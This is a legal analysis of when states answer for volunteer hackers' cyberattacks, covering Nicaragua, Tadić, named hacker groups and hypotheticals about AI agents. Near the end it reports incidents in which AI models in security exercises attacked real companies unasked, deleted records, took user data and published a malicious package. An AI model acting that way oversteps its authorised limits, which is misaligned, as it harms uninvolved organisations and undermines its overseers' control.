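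Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) makes the fullest argument for treating instructions, direction and control as three separate grounds. It relies mainly on the article's drafting history. In 1974 an earlier rapporteur, Roberto Ago, proposed to cover only people "acting on behalf of" a state, which meant showing that the state had appointed them to a task. Crawford found this too narrow, because a state that plans something unlawful rarely leaves proof of an express order. In 1998 he proposed "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of" a state. The Commission's drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that direction and control would not both be required.

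This history is good evidence that any one of the three is enough, as the Commission itself said. It is weaker evidence that "direction" has a distinct meaning, since the Commission went on to discuss direction and control together without defining either. Mačák fills the gap with his own definitions, and the Chinese and European experts largely follow him, although he reviewed their report, so their agreement is not fully independent. On this reading, the three grounds work as follows:

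- **Instructions:** an official charges someone with a particular operation, and that person carries it out. One message can be enough.
- **Direction:** a state guides people who are subordinate to it over a period of time, without necessarily giving an express order for each act. Threats or rewards are evidence of such a relationship, as the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found in a 2005 dispute over South Korean memory chips.
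- **Control:** the state has power over the operation from beginning to end, including the power to stop it.

Mačák's example of direction is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Reports suggest that teams of programmers, some of them criminals, wrote separate parts of it without knowing the whole plan. If a state paid and guided them for months, he argues, it directed them, because the relationship was more continuous than a single instruction but looser than control. No court has yet decided a cyber case on this basis.

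When a hacker goes too far, the state's responsibility depends on whether it gave instructions or controlled the operation. A state that gives instructions is generally not responsible for acts that clearly go beyond them. For example, if a government hires a company to test its own networks and the company uses its access to attack another country, the government is not responsible for the attack. But a state that controls an operation remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignore a particular order. Mačák argues that a state whose officials deliberately leave the details of their instructions open risks responsibility for how their listeners fill them in.

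### Why money, weapons and targets were not enough in Nicaragua

The meaning of "control" comes mainly from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States in the 1980s. The United States supported the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua claimed, among other things, that the United States was responsible for the contras' violations of humanitarian law.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras, and taken part in choosing their targets and planning their operations. It held that this was not enough in itself to attribute the contras' acts to the United States, even if the American role had been decisive. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The Court reasoned that the contras could well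 have committed such acts without American control.

The Court reached a different result for the mining of Nicaraguan ports in early 1984 and held the United States responsible. Men paid by a US agency, or acting on its instructions, laid the mines while American agents supervised them and gave logistical support. The United States funded both the miners and the contras, but with the mining, American officials had ordered and supervised the wrongful act itself.

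Posting a list of target websites could make Ukraine responsible for volunteers' DDoS attacks on them, even though choosing the contras' targets did not make the United States responsible for the contras' conduct. Nicaragua's complaint about the contras concerned abuses they committed during their operations, and an order to attack an army depot is not an order to kill the prisoners taken there. In a DDoS attack, the injured state complains about the attack on the listed target itself, so an order to hit that target can be an instruction to commit the wrong.

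### The tribunal's reply in Tadić

The effective control test was challenged in 1999 in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in Bosnia. Some of the charges required an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

The Appeals Chamber argued that the required degree of control should vary with the facts and need not always be high. It was concerned that states could otherwise use private persons to do what their own officials may not do, and then disown them. Members of an organised group normally follow its rules and chain of command. The Chamber therefore reasoned that if a state controls the group as a whole, there is no need to prove that it ordered each operation.

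The Chamber therefore adopted the overall control test. As later judgments applied it, the state must support the group, for instance with money, training or equipment, and must also help organise, coordinate or plan its operations. Mačák thinks that supplying a hacker group with malware and coordinating its choice of targets would probably be enough, although it would not amount to effective control.

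The lower test applies only to organised groups. The Chamber kept the stricter standard for individuals and for groups without a military structure. Rodenhäuser likewise notes that lawyers use the lower test for groups whose leaders can impose rules and discipline. A crowd that gathers in a chat channel has no such leaders, even if thousands of people take part. A government could therefore pay for the channel's tools and discuss its plans without gaining overall control in the legal sense.

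### The Court's answer in the Bosnian Genocide case

In 2007 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serb army extensive support and had even paid officers' salaries. Under the overall control test, that support would have been a strong basis for attribution.

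The Court kept the effective control test. It held that a claimant must show instructions or control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred", rather than over the group's activity in general. It found that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Yugoslavia's instructions or effective control. The killings were therefore not Serbia's acts, although Serbia had broken its separate duty to try to prevent the genocide.

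The Court accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but said that using it for state responsibility stretched the link between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Mačák agrees and adds that the tribunal could try Tadić without deciding any question of state responsibility. He argues that a rule for deciding which laws of war apply is different from a rule for deciding who is responsible for a breach.

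Most courts and scholars have sided with the International Court of Justice. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report cites the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland as taking the same view for cyber operations. But the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Criminal Court use overall control for organised armed groups, and Chatham House says it is generally considered enough in the context of humanitarian law. Ukraine could therefore rely on overall control in a claim about wartime hacking with more support than Denmark could in a claim about peacetime sabotage.

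### Adoption after the event

A state can become legally responsible for an attack that nobody in its government ordered if it later adopts the attack as its own. Under Article 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution, conduct becomes the state's act "if and to the extent that the State acknowledges and adopts" it as its own.

The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Before militants stormed it on 4 November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on young Iranians to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this general call did not authorise them to invade the embassy, and that Khomeini's congratulations afterwards did not turn the initial assault into an act of Iran. Iran was responsible at that stage only for failing to protect the embassy. But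 on 17 November Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the former shah and his property, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of the Iranian state and the militants were its agents.

The result changed because the state decided to continue the wrong as its own policy. Praise for hackers usually doesn't show such a decision. Bashar al-Assad called the Syrian Electronic Army a real army in virtual reality, which expressed approval but did not accept any particular attack as Syria's own. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic hackers had interfered in the US election. Chatham House thinks this would probably not have been enough to make the hacking Russia's own act, but that a clear endorsement of it as part of a Russian state effort might have been.

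Timing makes adoption harder to apply to most volunteer attacks. Militants still held the US embassy in Tehran when Khomeini issued his decree, whereas a DDoS attack may be over before a minister hears about it. The Chinese and European experts accept that a state can adopt conduct retroactively, but they require a clear and explicit statement from the highest level of government and do not count silently benefiting from the conduct. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests that a state could also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect the hackers from attempts to stop them.

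### Do the IT Army's lists count as instructions?

Rodenhäuser applies these rules to civilian hackers in general and concludes that a state does not become responsible by encouraging loose groups that meet on forums or messaging apps, by sharing their goals, or by giving them malware to use as they please. But if its armed forces or intelligence services tell volunteers to launch DDoS attacks on a specific set of targets, the state is probably responsible for any resulting breach of international law.

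Fedorov's appeal for IT Army volunteers was encouragement, but the posts on the group's channel, which listed addresses, were much closer to instructions. They were also far more specific than Khomeini's call to attack the United States.

The main legal objection to attribution is that the operators of the IT Army's channel did not know whom they were addressing. Mačák thinks a call to unspecified patriotic hackers is insufficient, because the hacker must in fact be subordinate to the state when the state decides on the operation. His example of a valid instruction is a state ordering a university IT department to attack a designated target. The IT Army designated targets but did not assign anyone to attack them, and subscribers who ignored a post faced no penalty.

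Rodenhäuser's view seems better for attacks on listed sites. Mačák himself accepts that a hacker can become subordinate to the state simply by accepting an instruction and acting on it. States have also long used volunteers and other auxiliaries without making them part of the state apparatus. If an official could avoid responsibility by sending the same order to 300,000 strangers instead of one, the rule on instructions would be easy to evade. No court has decided the point, however, and a cautious judge could require some prior relationship between the official and the attacker.

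Even on Rodenhäuser's view, Russia would have to prove several facts about each attack:

- **The person who posted the target acted for Ukraine.** Outsiders know little about who ran the channel from day to day, and a post by an organiser may have begun as a subscriber's suggestion.
- **The attacker acted on the post.** Since few of the recorded attacks came on the day of promotion, many attackers may have chosen the same well-known Russian targets by themselves.
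- **The attack stayed within the task.** A volunteer who moved from a listed bank to an unlisted hospital would probably be acting alone. On the other hand, the first task invited "any vectors" of attack, so Ukraine could hardly disown a volunteer merely for choosing data theft instead of DDoS against a listed bank.

The attack by the Canadian web developer in the first section would thus probably be Ukraine's act if the developer took the bank's address from the channel while it was under official direction. If the developer had instead looked up a Russian bank on their own, out of anger at the invasion, the attack would be a private act.

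Volunteers lent cloud computing accounts to the organisers. If a Ukrainian official used those accounts to attack a Russian company, Ukraine would be responsible under Article 4, because the official carried out the attack and the volunteers supplied only the equipment. Article 4 would also cover the operations of the IT Army's in-house team if, as Soesanto believes, that team consisted of defence and intelligence staff.

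The operations of Kyber Sprotyv, the Ukrainian group that breaks into Russian email accounts, would also need to be examined one by one. Its apparent partner, the National Resistance Center, belongs to Ukraine's Special Operations Forces, so an order from the Center to enter an officer's mailbox would be a state instruction. The group's attack on the fencer Anna Smirnova looks like its own idea. There is no public proof of an order for either operation.

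### Killnet: a shared enemy is not an order

On the public evidence, Killnet's attacks are not Russia's acts. Its choice of victims matched Russian interests, but common goals do not show that the group was subordinate to the state. Mačák reaches the same conclusion about the Honker group in China, whose targets included Taiwan, Japanese institutions and a Tibetan dissident.

Tolerating Killnet does not by itself make Russia responsible for the group's attacks under Article 8. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's experts agree that sheltering hackers, approving of them or giving them general support is insufficient. To make Russia responsible for the October 2022 attacks on American airports, for example, the United States would have to show that a Russian official assigned Killnet those targets or controlled that operation. Because KillMilk later handed the Killnet name to Deanon Club,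 proof of an order to KillMilk in 2022 would not show who directed an attack in 2024.

### NoName057(16): a state body running the software

Among the large volunteer groups, the case for attribution is strongest for NoName057(16), because CISM, the Russian youth-monitoring centre, allegedly ran the group and selected its targets.

An injured state would first have to prove CISM's connection to the Russian state. The American agencies call it a state body, and Putin established it by order, but founding an organisation does not by itself make the state responsible for what it does later. If CISM is an organ in law or in fact, its employees' official acts are Russia's acts. If it is separate, Article 5 would make the attacks Russia's acts only if CISM was exercising public powers that Russian law had given it, and its declared task of monitoring internet safety does not obviously include blocking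 Danish websites. If Article 5 does not apply either, the injured state would need evidence that a Russian official had instructed, directed or controlled CISM.

It would also have to rule out that the employees were running a private project. The alleged involvement of the general director and the deputy director makes this less likely, though both men deny any involvement. Use of CISM's budget and staff would be stronger evidence against a private project.

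The connection between CISM and the volunteers would be easier to establish. The site lists the administrators send to each recruit's program are close to the specific orders the International Court of Justice requires. The administrators also have practical control of the operation, because they decide when the traffic to a site begins and can redirect it. Recruits can leave, but while the program runs they decide almost nothing about the attack.

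Many recruits may not know that a state body is involved, but this probably makes no difference, because Article 8 depends on whether a person is in fact acting on a state's instructions. The payments in dCoin add little by themselves, but they could support a finding of direction in Mačák's sense, since they reward recruits for doing what the organisers want.

If prosecutors can prove their account, the attacks on listed sites should be attributable to Russia under the effective control test, without the need for a looser one.

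### The Cyber Army of Russia Reborn: a GRU sponsor is not enough

A state body's link to the group is clearer in the CARR case than in NoName057(16)'s, but its link to individual attacks is weaker. The GRU is a Russian state organ, and US prosecutors say it founded, funded and directed CARR. In Nicaragua, however, the International Court of Justice held that organising and financing a force did not make the force's conduct attributable to the sponsor. Attribution therefore depends on what "directed" meant in each operation.

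The instructions that prosecutors describe concerned kinds of victims. Suppose the message was "attack American water systems" and a member found an exposed control panel in Texas by searching the internet. Under the effective control test, Russia could argue that it neither chose the town nor controlled the intrusion. The injured state could reply that an instruction to attack water systems covers an attack on any one of them, since an instruction may be broad as long as it authorises the unlawful act. This reply is reasonable if the GRU asked for sabotage, but much weaker if the GRU only wanted DDoS attacks on websites and CARR's members attacked pumps on their own initiative.

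Mačák's idea of direction fits the alleged relationship better. A GRU officer who pays for a group's tools and repeatedly guides its leaders' choice of victims has a continuing relationship with them and uses money to induce them. Proof that the leaders depended on the money and followed the guidance would support state responsibility even if no order named the town. But many lawyers treat direction and control as one standard, so a court might still require effective control.

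The case would be easier to make under the overall control test. If the allegations are true, the GRU supported CARR and took part in planning. The remaining issue would be whether CARR, which had more than 100 members, some of them minors, had leaders who could enforce rules. The indictment refers to leaders, which is some evidence of organisation, but does not establish that the group had the discipline of an armed force.

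Attribution also depends on when each attack happened. If CARR's administrators did break with the GRU in September 2024, the later incidents at the Los Angeles meat plant and the Danish waterworks are probably not Russia's own acts, however closely the GRU had worked with the same people that summer. Even if CARR and Z-Pentest were one group, as the prosecutors say, that would not prove that the GRU kept directing it after the break.

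For the DDoS attacks before September 2024, the most useful evidence would concern the services the GRU allegedly paid for. If an officer bought an attack on a named website from a criminal service, the purchase was an instruction to attack that website, but if the officer bought a subscription and let CARR choose how to use it, the purchase was only support.

### Should the test be lower?

Critics of the effective control test argue that it suits wars in which states supplied the guns and tanks. The International Court of Justice applied it in Nicaragua's case in 1986, before the World Wide Web existed. Hackers can buy their tools cheaply without any government's help, as Chatham House points out, so a state can benefit from their attacks while keeping its distance. Critics say a government can now arrange its contacts with hackers to fall just short of effective control.

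Scholars have proposed several alternatives to the effective control test. Scott Shackelford, an American scholar of cyber law, favours a flexible standard similar to overall control. The law professor Peter Margulies proposes "virtual control", under which a state that funds or otherwise supports a hacker group would have to prove that it was not responsible for the group's conduct. Other writers suggest "soft control", which would take account of influence through ideology and shared strategic aims. Mačák thinks effective control is the law today but sees room for an intermediate test in future.

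Supporters of a lower test can point out that Article 8 grew from Ago's narrow formula to three grounds, and that the Commission left some flexibility by saying that control depends on the facts of each case. They can also point out that many states accepted the American use of force in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which some lawyers read as support for holding a state responsible when it harbours terrorists. Mačák replies that states have not shown a similar practice for cyber operations. The Articles allow special rules of attribution, but states have to create them, and few have shown interest in doing so.

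The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would make false accusations easier. If a government can blame another state for any hacker that state once funded, it may take countermeasures against a state that did not want the attack. This risk is higher with hackers than with guerrillas, because hackers disguise their location and imitate one another. The overall control test would reduce the risk somewhat by requiring joint planning. The virtual control test offers much less protection, because an accused state often cannot prove that it had nothing to do with an attack.

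Reform is also difficult because states that benefit from the present rules would have to agree to change them. Chatham House expects that any change would take years and suggests concentrating on states' responsibility for harbouring or inciting hackers. This would remove the need to prove that a state controlled every attack, but the state would be responsible only for harbouring or incitement, which is usually a lesser wrong than the attack itself.

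Applying the overall control test instead of the stricter effective control test could change the result for CARR. It probably would not for Killnet, because evidence of joint planning is missing, or for the IT Army's open channel, because its subscribers were not an organised group. For NoName057(16), the alleged target lists and software already come close to satisfying effective control. A lower legal threshold would not remove the main obstacle there, which is proving the facts.

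### Where Chinese and European experts differ

The experts in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report agree on most of these rules, including the current status of effective control. They also reject the idea that a state must prove its innocence whenever an attack comes from its infrastructure. They disagree mainly about evidence, which the Articles on State Responsibility do not cover.

The Chinese team thinks that the accusing state generally bears the burden of proof, even in a dispute that never reaches a court. The European team accepts that an accuser should substantiate its claim, but thinks a burden of proof in the strict sense applies only in courts and other third-party procedures. The Chinese team also argues that a state must meet some threshold of evidence before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence, though it concedes that the threshold is unclear. The European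 team finds no specific standard of evidence in international law outside third-party procedures. It thinks the accuser acts at its own risk, because its response may be unlawful if the accusation is mistaken.

The two teams emphasize different points about the state where an attack originates. The Chinese team infers from a 2015 UN report that an accuser who traces an attack to a country's territory or infrastructure needs further evidence to blame its government. The European team stresses that once the government has a duty to act, it must at least stop a continuing wrongful operation, even if the operation is not its own.

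The sharpest disagreement is over evidence a state obtains unlawfully. Suppose Danish intelligence officers broke into a server in Russia and copied messages in which CISM's managers ordered attacks on Danish parties. The European team would let Denmark rely on the messages if Denmark's conclusion was correct, but would hold it responsible for any unlawful intrusion. The Chinese team would not let Denmark base a public accusation on the messages, and would consider countermeasures based on that accusation unlawful. This matters especially for volunteer groups, because the order connecting an official to a hacker may exist only in a private chat.

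## How do the attribution rules apply when volunteers use AI?

Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the rule that usually decides whether a volunteer's attack is a state's act, covers the conduct of "a person or group of persons". An AI agent is not a person, so if a volunteer tells an agent to break into a bank and leaves it to work unsupervised, the law can attribute only the volunteer's conduct to a state. An injured country therefore has to connect the agent to the person who ran it, and then that person to the state.

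The second connection depends on the usual tests of instructions, direction and control. Lawyers disagree about whether AI weakens the first connection. The experts in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report warn that systems which act with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency that responsibility traditionally requires. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop on military cyber operations. Some participants thought that AI changes these operations only in degree, because their possible effects stay the same. Others thought the technology was developing too fast for lawyers to be sure.

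### A person still starts the agent

Samuli Haataja, a lecturer at Griffith Law School, defends the first connection in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Haataja regards autonomous cyber systems as tools. States are abstract entities that can act only through people, so attribution depends on what those people did with the tool. Autonomy means only that, once somebody has chosen a goal, the system can pursue it without further outside instructions.

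Haataja's two main examples differ in how predictable they were. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had to work inside a plant where it could not reach its makers' servers, so they wrote all of its functions into the code. Mayhem won a contest for autonomous systems that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2016. It chose which flaws to repair and which rivals to attack, and its choices often surprised its developers. Haataja thinks the same rules apply to both, because people gave each system its goal.

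A state can also be responsible for damage it did not expect. Under the Articles, its intent matters only if the obligation it broke requires intent. In one of Haataja's examples, a state instructs a private group to launch an autonomous tool against a uranium plant, and the tool also disrupts a plant in a third country. Both attacks are attributed to the state, because the damage in the third country resulted from how the group carried out its task. If the group had programmed the tool to pursue an unrelated goal of the group's, that part of the damage would not be attributed to the state.

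Haataja, writing before volunteers could use today's AI agents, reasons that software cannot go outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming. That reasoning fits today's agents poorly, because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Boutin explains in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that such models learn patterns from data, that even their developers usually cannot explain a particular result, and that some behave in unexpected ways. The company that trained the model, the volunteer who typed the request and perhaps an official who named the target all influence what a volunteer's agent does.

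Haataja's conclusion about the first connection holds despite this objection, because a person who sends out an agent without being able to predict its actions has still sent it out. The objection matters more for the second connection, because a state that gave a volunteer an order did not necessarily order everything the volunteer's agent then did.

The *Tallinn Manual* treats the ability to halt an operation under way as part of effective control. This causes a similar difficulty, because nobody can recall an AI agent working inside a network cut off from the internet. Haataja replies that people exercised their control in advance, when they programmed and launched the tool. He accepts that this reply works for a state only if the state already had effective control over the volunteer at that time.

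### Could the agent itself be a state organ?

Magdalena Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, would let the law attribute a machine's conduct directly to a state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) distinguishes today's autonomous weapons, which choose among targets of a type that people have defined, from future weapons that could change their own rules of operation. She thinks existing law already covers both, because a commander is an organ of the state and is responsible for the decision to use the weapon.

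Pacholska worries that the future weapons could lead to unfair treatment of commanders. Suppose a weapon passes its legal review, the commander uses it in conditions like those of the tests, and it malfunctions and kills civilians. If the state's responsibility depends on finding that the commander did something wrong, the commander may face military justice for a machine's failure. She therefore suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, much like an organ, so that its conduct is the state's own. She relies on a case about the United Nations in which the International Court of Justice broadly defined an agent as "any person through whom it acts".

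Pacholska presents this as a change to the law and concedes that the Court had human agents in mind. She also thinks lawyers would need to work out how rules made for officials would apply to objects. International law has special regimes for some objects, such as a state's space objects, but no general rule that a state is responsible for its objects.

Haataja's analysis suggests that the change is unnecessary. Haataja considers a future in which a country gives software legal personality, perhaps to escape responsibility for what the software does. The software could still count as an organ of the state, or as an entity acting on the state's instructions, because someone must create it and give it a purpose. Pacholska's proposal does not go as far, since it does not make machines legal persons. Some earlier writers were stricter than both and denied that a state answers for a fully autonomous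 machine unless it directly and effectively controls the machine's conduct.

For volunteers, the main limit of Pacholska's proposal is that it covers only weapons that a state fields, so it would not make a state responsible for an agent that a student downloads and runs at home. The proposal could matter if a government ran the agent itself and let volunteers use it.

### Step 1: a ministry calls for attacks

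Attribution depends heavily on the arrangement between the government and the volunteers, as a hypothetical case shows. Countries A and B are in a dispute. A's digital ministry wants volunteers to attack B, and a thousand volunteers have AI agents. In this example, each attack would breach an obligation that A owes to B if the attack counts as A's act.

The ministry first posts a message urging everyone with an AI agent to attack B's economy. The resulting attacks are private acts because the ministry did not instruct anyone to carry out a particular operation. For the same reason, Khomeini's general call to attack the United States did not make the storming of its embassy an act of Iran.

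B's lawyers could find some support for the opposite view. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 mentions states that supplement their own action by "recruiting or instigating" private persons as auxiliaries, and the ministry's message could count as instigation. James Crawford also accepted that instructions may be open-ended. But the same commentary requires the instructions to relate to the conduct that broke the law. An order can be vague if it is given to someone who has agreed to carry it out, but an appeal to the public is not an order to anyone in particular.

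AI makes a government's general appeals to volunteers more dangerous. In the past, most volunteers wouldn't have known how to act on a call to attack an economy. Now they can paste a ministry's message into an AI agent and ask it to suggest targets and a way into their systems. The message can then cause more harm, but it is no closer to being an instruction, because the volunteer and the agent supply the missing details.

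### Step 2: the ministry posts 50 targets

The ministry then publishes the addresses of 50 companies and agencies in B. If volunteers took their targets from the list, their attacks on those 50 are probably A's acts. Attacks on anyone else remain private acts, except for stray damage of the kind described in step 5. The result is the same whether a volunteer floods a listed site with traffic or sends an AI agent to break into it, because the ministry specified the targets but not the means.

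Some volunteers set their AI agents to watch the ministry's channel and attack whatever appears there. The ministry might add a bank while a volunteer is asleep, and the agent might break into it before the volunteer wakes up. The better view is that the volunteer still acted on the ministry's instruction, having decided in advance to obey whatever it posted. NoName057(16)'s recruits also don't study their target lists, and the software that attacks the listed sites for them contains no AI agent.

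These arrangements also weaken Mačák's objection that hackers who answer a public call are not subordinate to the state. A volunteer whose agent automatically follows the channel's instructions has given up the choice of victim, which is a strong form of subordination. The objection still holds for a volunteer whose agent reads the ministry's list along with news reports and other hackers' suggestions and then chooses the targets itself.

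### Step 3: the ministry gives away an AI agent

In the third step, the ministry builds an AI agent for breaking into networks and lets volunteers download it and use it as they like, but publishes no targets. The volunteers' attacks are private acts, as they would be if the ministry had handed out ordinary malware. Whether A breaks the law by handing out the agent is a separate question.

The answer changes if the ministry made the important choices before it gave the agent away. Suppose the agent comes with standing instructions, which most users never see, to look for power companies in B. A volunteer who only presses "start" is then carrying out the ministry's choice of victim. As Haataja puts it, a state's instructions can be translated into a tool's programming. Boutin similarly writes that developers' requirements define the limits within which a system operates.

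Many tools would fall between these cases. An agent might suggest power companies in B as targets but let the user enter a different one. B would have a good argument for attribution where volunteers accepted the suggestion and a poor one where they replaced it, though the attacks might look identical from outside.

### Step 4: the ministry runs the agent

In the fourth step, the ministry keeps the agent on its own servers and updates the target list every morning. Volunteers log in, lend their internet connections or cloud accounts, and press a button. The attacks on listed targets are A's acts, and the case for attribution is stronger than in the earlier steps.

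There are two ways to reach this result. If the ministry's staff launch the attacks, Article 4 applies, since the volunteers have only lent equipment. If the volunteers launch them, the ministry still has effective control under Article 8, since it decides whom the agent attacks and can stop it at any moment. Haataja cites Hannah Tonkin, who looks for similar signs of control over private military companies, such as whether the state had the decisive role in planning the particular operation, equipped the contractors and set specific goals. The ministry did all of these things.

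If a ministry rents the AI model from a company, the company could also stop the attacks by closing the ministry's account. That power would not make the attacks the company's operation, because the company does not choose the victims.

If the ministry also lets volunteers enter their own targets, an unused power to intervene probably does not give it effective control over those attacks, because the test requires the state to actually use its power over an operation. B would reply that the break-ins took place on a government computer with a government AI agent. Pacholska's proposal would support B, because A deployed the agent. Under existing law, B would have a stronger case if it proved that officials saw a particular attack in progress and chose to continue it.

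### Step 5: the agent strikes a hospital

The ministry now learns that an agent has encrypted the records of a hospital in B that nobody had named as a target. Whether the attack is A's act depends first on who was running the agent.

If the ministry's own staff were running the AI agent in their official capacity, State A is responsible under Article 7 even if they broke their orders. The International Law Commission's commentary cites Spain's 1898 argument that without such a rule a state could hide behind its orders, because outsiders can rarely prove whether an official obeyed them. That argument is at least as strong for an AI agent, which may leave no understandable reason for its choice. Haataja adds that the test is whether the official acted with apparent authority, not whether the software did.

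Article 7 does not cover private volunteers. If State A had effective control of their operation, A is responsible for the attack even if they ignored an instruction. If A only gave them instructions, its responsibility depends, under the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8, on whether the unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it.

If the agent was working through the list on the ministry's own server, as in step 4, the attack on the hospital is probably A's act, even if the ministry had written "no hospitals" at the top of the list. If a volunteer was running a private agent on a target from step 2, attribution depends on whether the attack was incidental to the authorised mission. In steps 1 and 3, the attack is private because there was no authorised mission.

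A's lawyers would cite another paragraph of the commentary, which limits direction and control to conduct that was an integral part of the operation. It excludes conduct "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with the operation that escaped the state's control. Similar words therefore appear to include an act in one paragraph and exclude it in the other. The most sensible way to reconcile them is to ask what the act was for. An act done to accomplish the mission is incidental to it, while an act that merely happened at the same time, such as a volunteer's theft of a patient's credit card, is only associated with it.

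The commentary also says that states are generally not responsible when private persons carry out lawful instructions in an unlawful way. This would not help A, because an instruction to break into foreign banks is itself unlawful.

### What is "incidental" for an agent that picks its own route?

The rule on incidental acts was developed for people, who can usually explain why they did something. A soldier who leaves the road to loot a house knows that looting was not part of the mission. An AI agent can take hundreds of small steps that nobody chose, and its explanation of them may be unreliable.

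Haataja reads "incidental" in terms of purpose, asking whether the agent was still trying to complete the task. Another reading depends on whether the state should have expected this kind of harm when it gave the instruction. Marques favours foreseeability for states that deploy AI tools, and argues that they are responsible for more than the outcomes they intended. Haataja also quotes a test for private military companies that combines purpose and risk. Under that test, whether the act was meant to help accomplish the mission is used to decide whether the state had accepted the likelihood of such an act.

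How the agent reached the hospital matters on either reading. Suppose the hospital shares an IT supplier with an insurance company on the target list, and the agent goes through the hospital's systems to reach the insurer. The *Tallinn Manual* gives a similar example, in which a company under a state's effective control cannot use the planned server and switches to one in a third country. The switch is incidental to the operation, but if the company also collects data about a business rival from that server, it is acting for itself.

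Suppose instead that the agent attacks the hospital because its name resembles the insurer's. The agent misidentified the target while trying to carry out the order, so the mistake is probably incidental too. The case is harder if the agent finishes the list and then adds the hospital because its goal was to cause as much disruption as possible. If the ministry set that goal, the attack is within it. If the volunteer set it, A has a good argument that the mission ended with the list. If the volunteer asked the agent to attack the hospital, the attack is private.

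These are realistic mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises where the task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and none of their instructions specified which systems were in scope.

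In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of add-on software for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Nobody had asked either model to attack any of these organisations.

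Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. One model ended its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real. Under a purpose test, the damage the models did was incidental to the task. If that test were applied to AI agents, a state would be responsible for almost any harm that followed from its instruction, however remote the victim, and the limit in the commentary would rarely apply.

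The risk test leaves more room for distinctions, but after these reports a government can hardly claim that it didn't know an agent might stray. Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. The test was designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't measure how often an agent with a reachable target would stray. Volunteers' agents would often have such a target, though some would not, because a listed company may be too well defended.

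Clear limits seem to make AI models less likely to carry out unauthorised attacks. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A ministry that posts targets without limits has therefore neglected an obvious precaution, and a court could reasonably treat damage beyond those targets as a risk it accepted. A ministry that names the permitted systems and forbids everything else has a better case under the rule on instructions, but it would still be responsible if it had effective control.

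Some experts doubt that attribution can depend this heavily on foreseeability. The Lieber Institute's account of the workshop notes that the effects of malware that rewrites itself with generative AI may be hard to foresee, and that methods of testing AI systems are limited. A government could argue that it should not be responsible for what nobody could have predicted. Marques answers that a state that releases an unpredictable tool into connected networks can foresee that something will go wrong, even if it cannot tell where. He would make an exception for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by a third party.

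A could also plead force majeure, arguing that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. Under Article 23 of the Articles, the plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had assumed the risk. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept force majeure for a simple mechanical malfunction but treat a failure in design differently. An agent that attacks the wrong hospital because nobody specified what was off limits looks more like a failure in design.

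Even if the attack is A's act, B still has to prove a breach. If A and B are at war, A might argue that the agent misidentified the hospital as a lawful military target. Pacholska thinks an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not violate the rule against directing attacks at civilians, and in 2005 an arbitral commission took a similar view of Eritrean shelling. But the people behind an attack must first do what is feasible to check the target, and a ministry that let an agent choose targets unchecked would find it hard to show that the mistake was reasonable. The argument also would not help A with the banks on its list, because it meant to hit them.

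### Twenty thousand operations

If each of the thousand volunteers runs 20 agents and each agent attacks one victim, there are 20,000 operations. The International Court of Justice requires state instructions or effective control for each operation, so applying its test strictly would mean examining each of the 20,000 attacks.

The arithmetic favours A. Suppose that about 20 attacks are worth making on each of the ministry's 50 targets, after which the sites are down or the data is gone and volunteers look elsewhere. The list then accounts for 50 × 20 = 1,000 attacks, whatever the total. If volunteers made only 1,000 attacks altogether, all of them could be A's acts. The share shrinks as AI raises the total:

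| Total operations | Operations on listed targets | Share that A answers for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

In both the first row and the last, A is responsible only for the 1,000 attacks it ordered. The AI agents added 19,000 attacks for which only the hackers are responsible. If B wants to argue that A's small attacks add up to a graver wrong, it can count only the 1,000.

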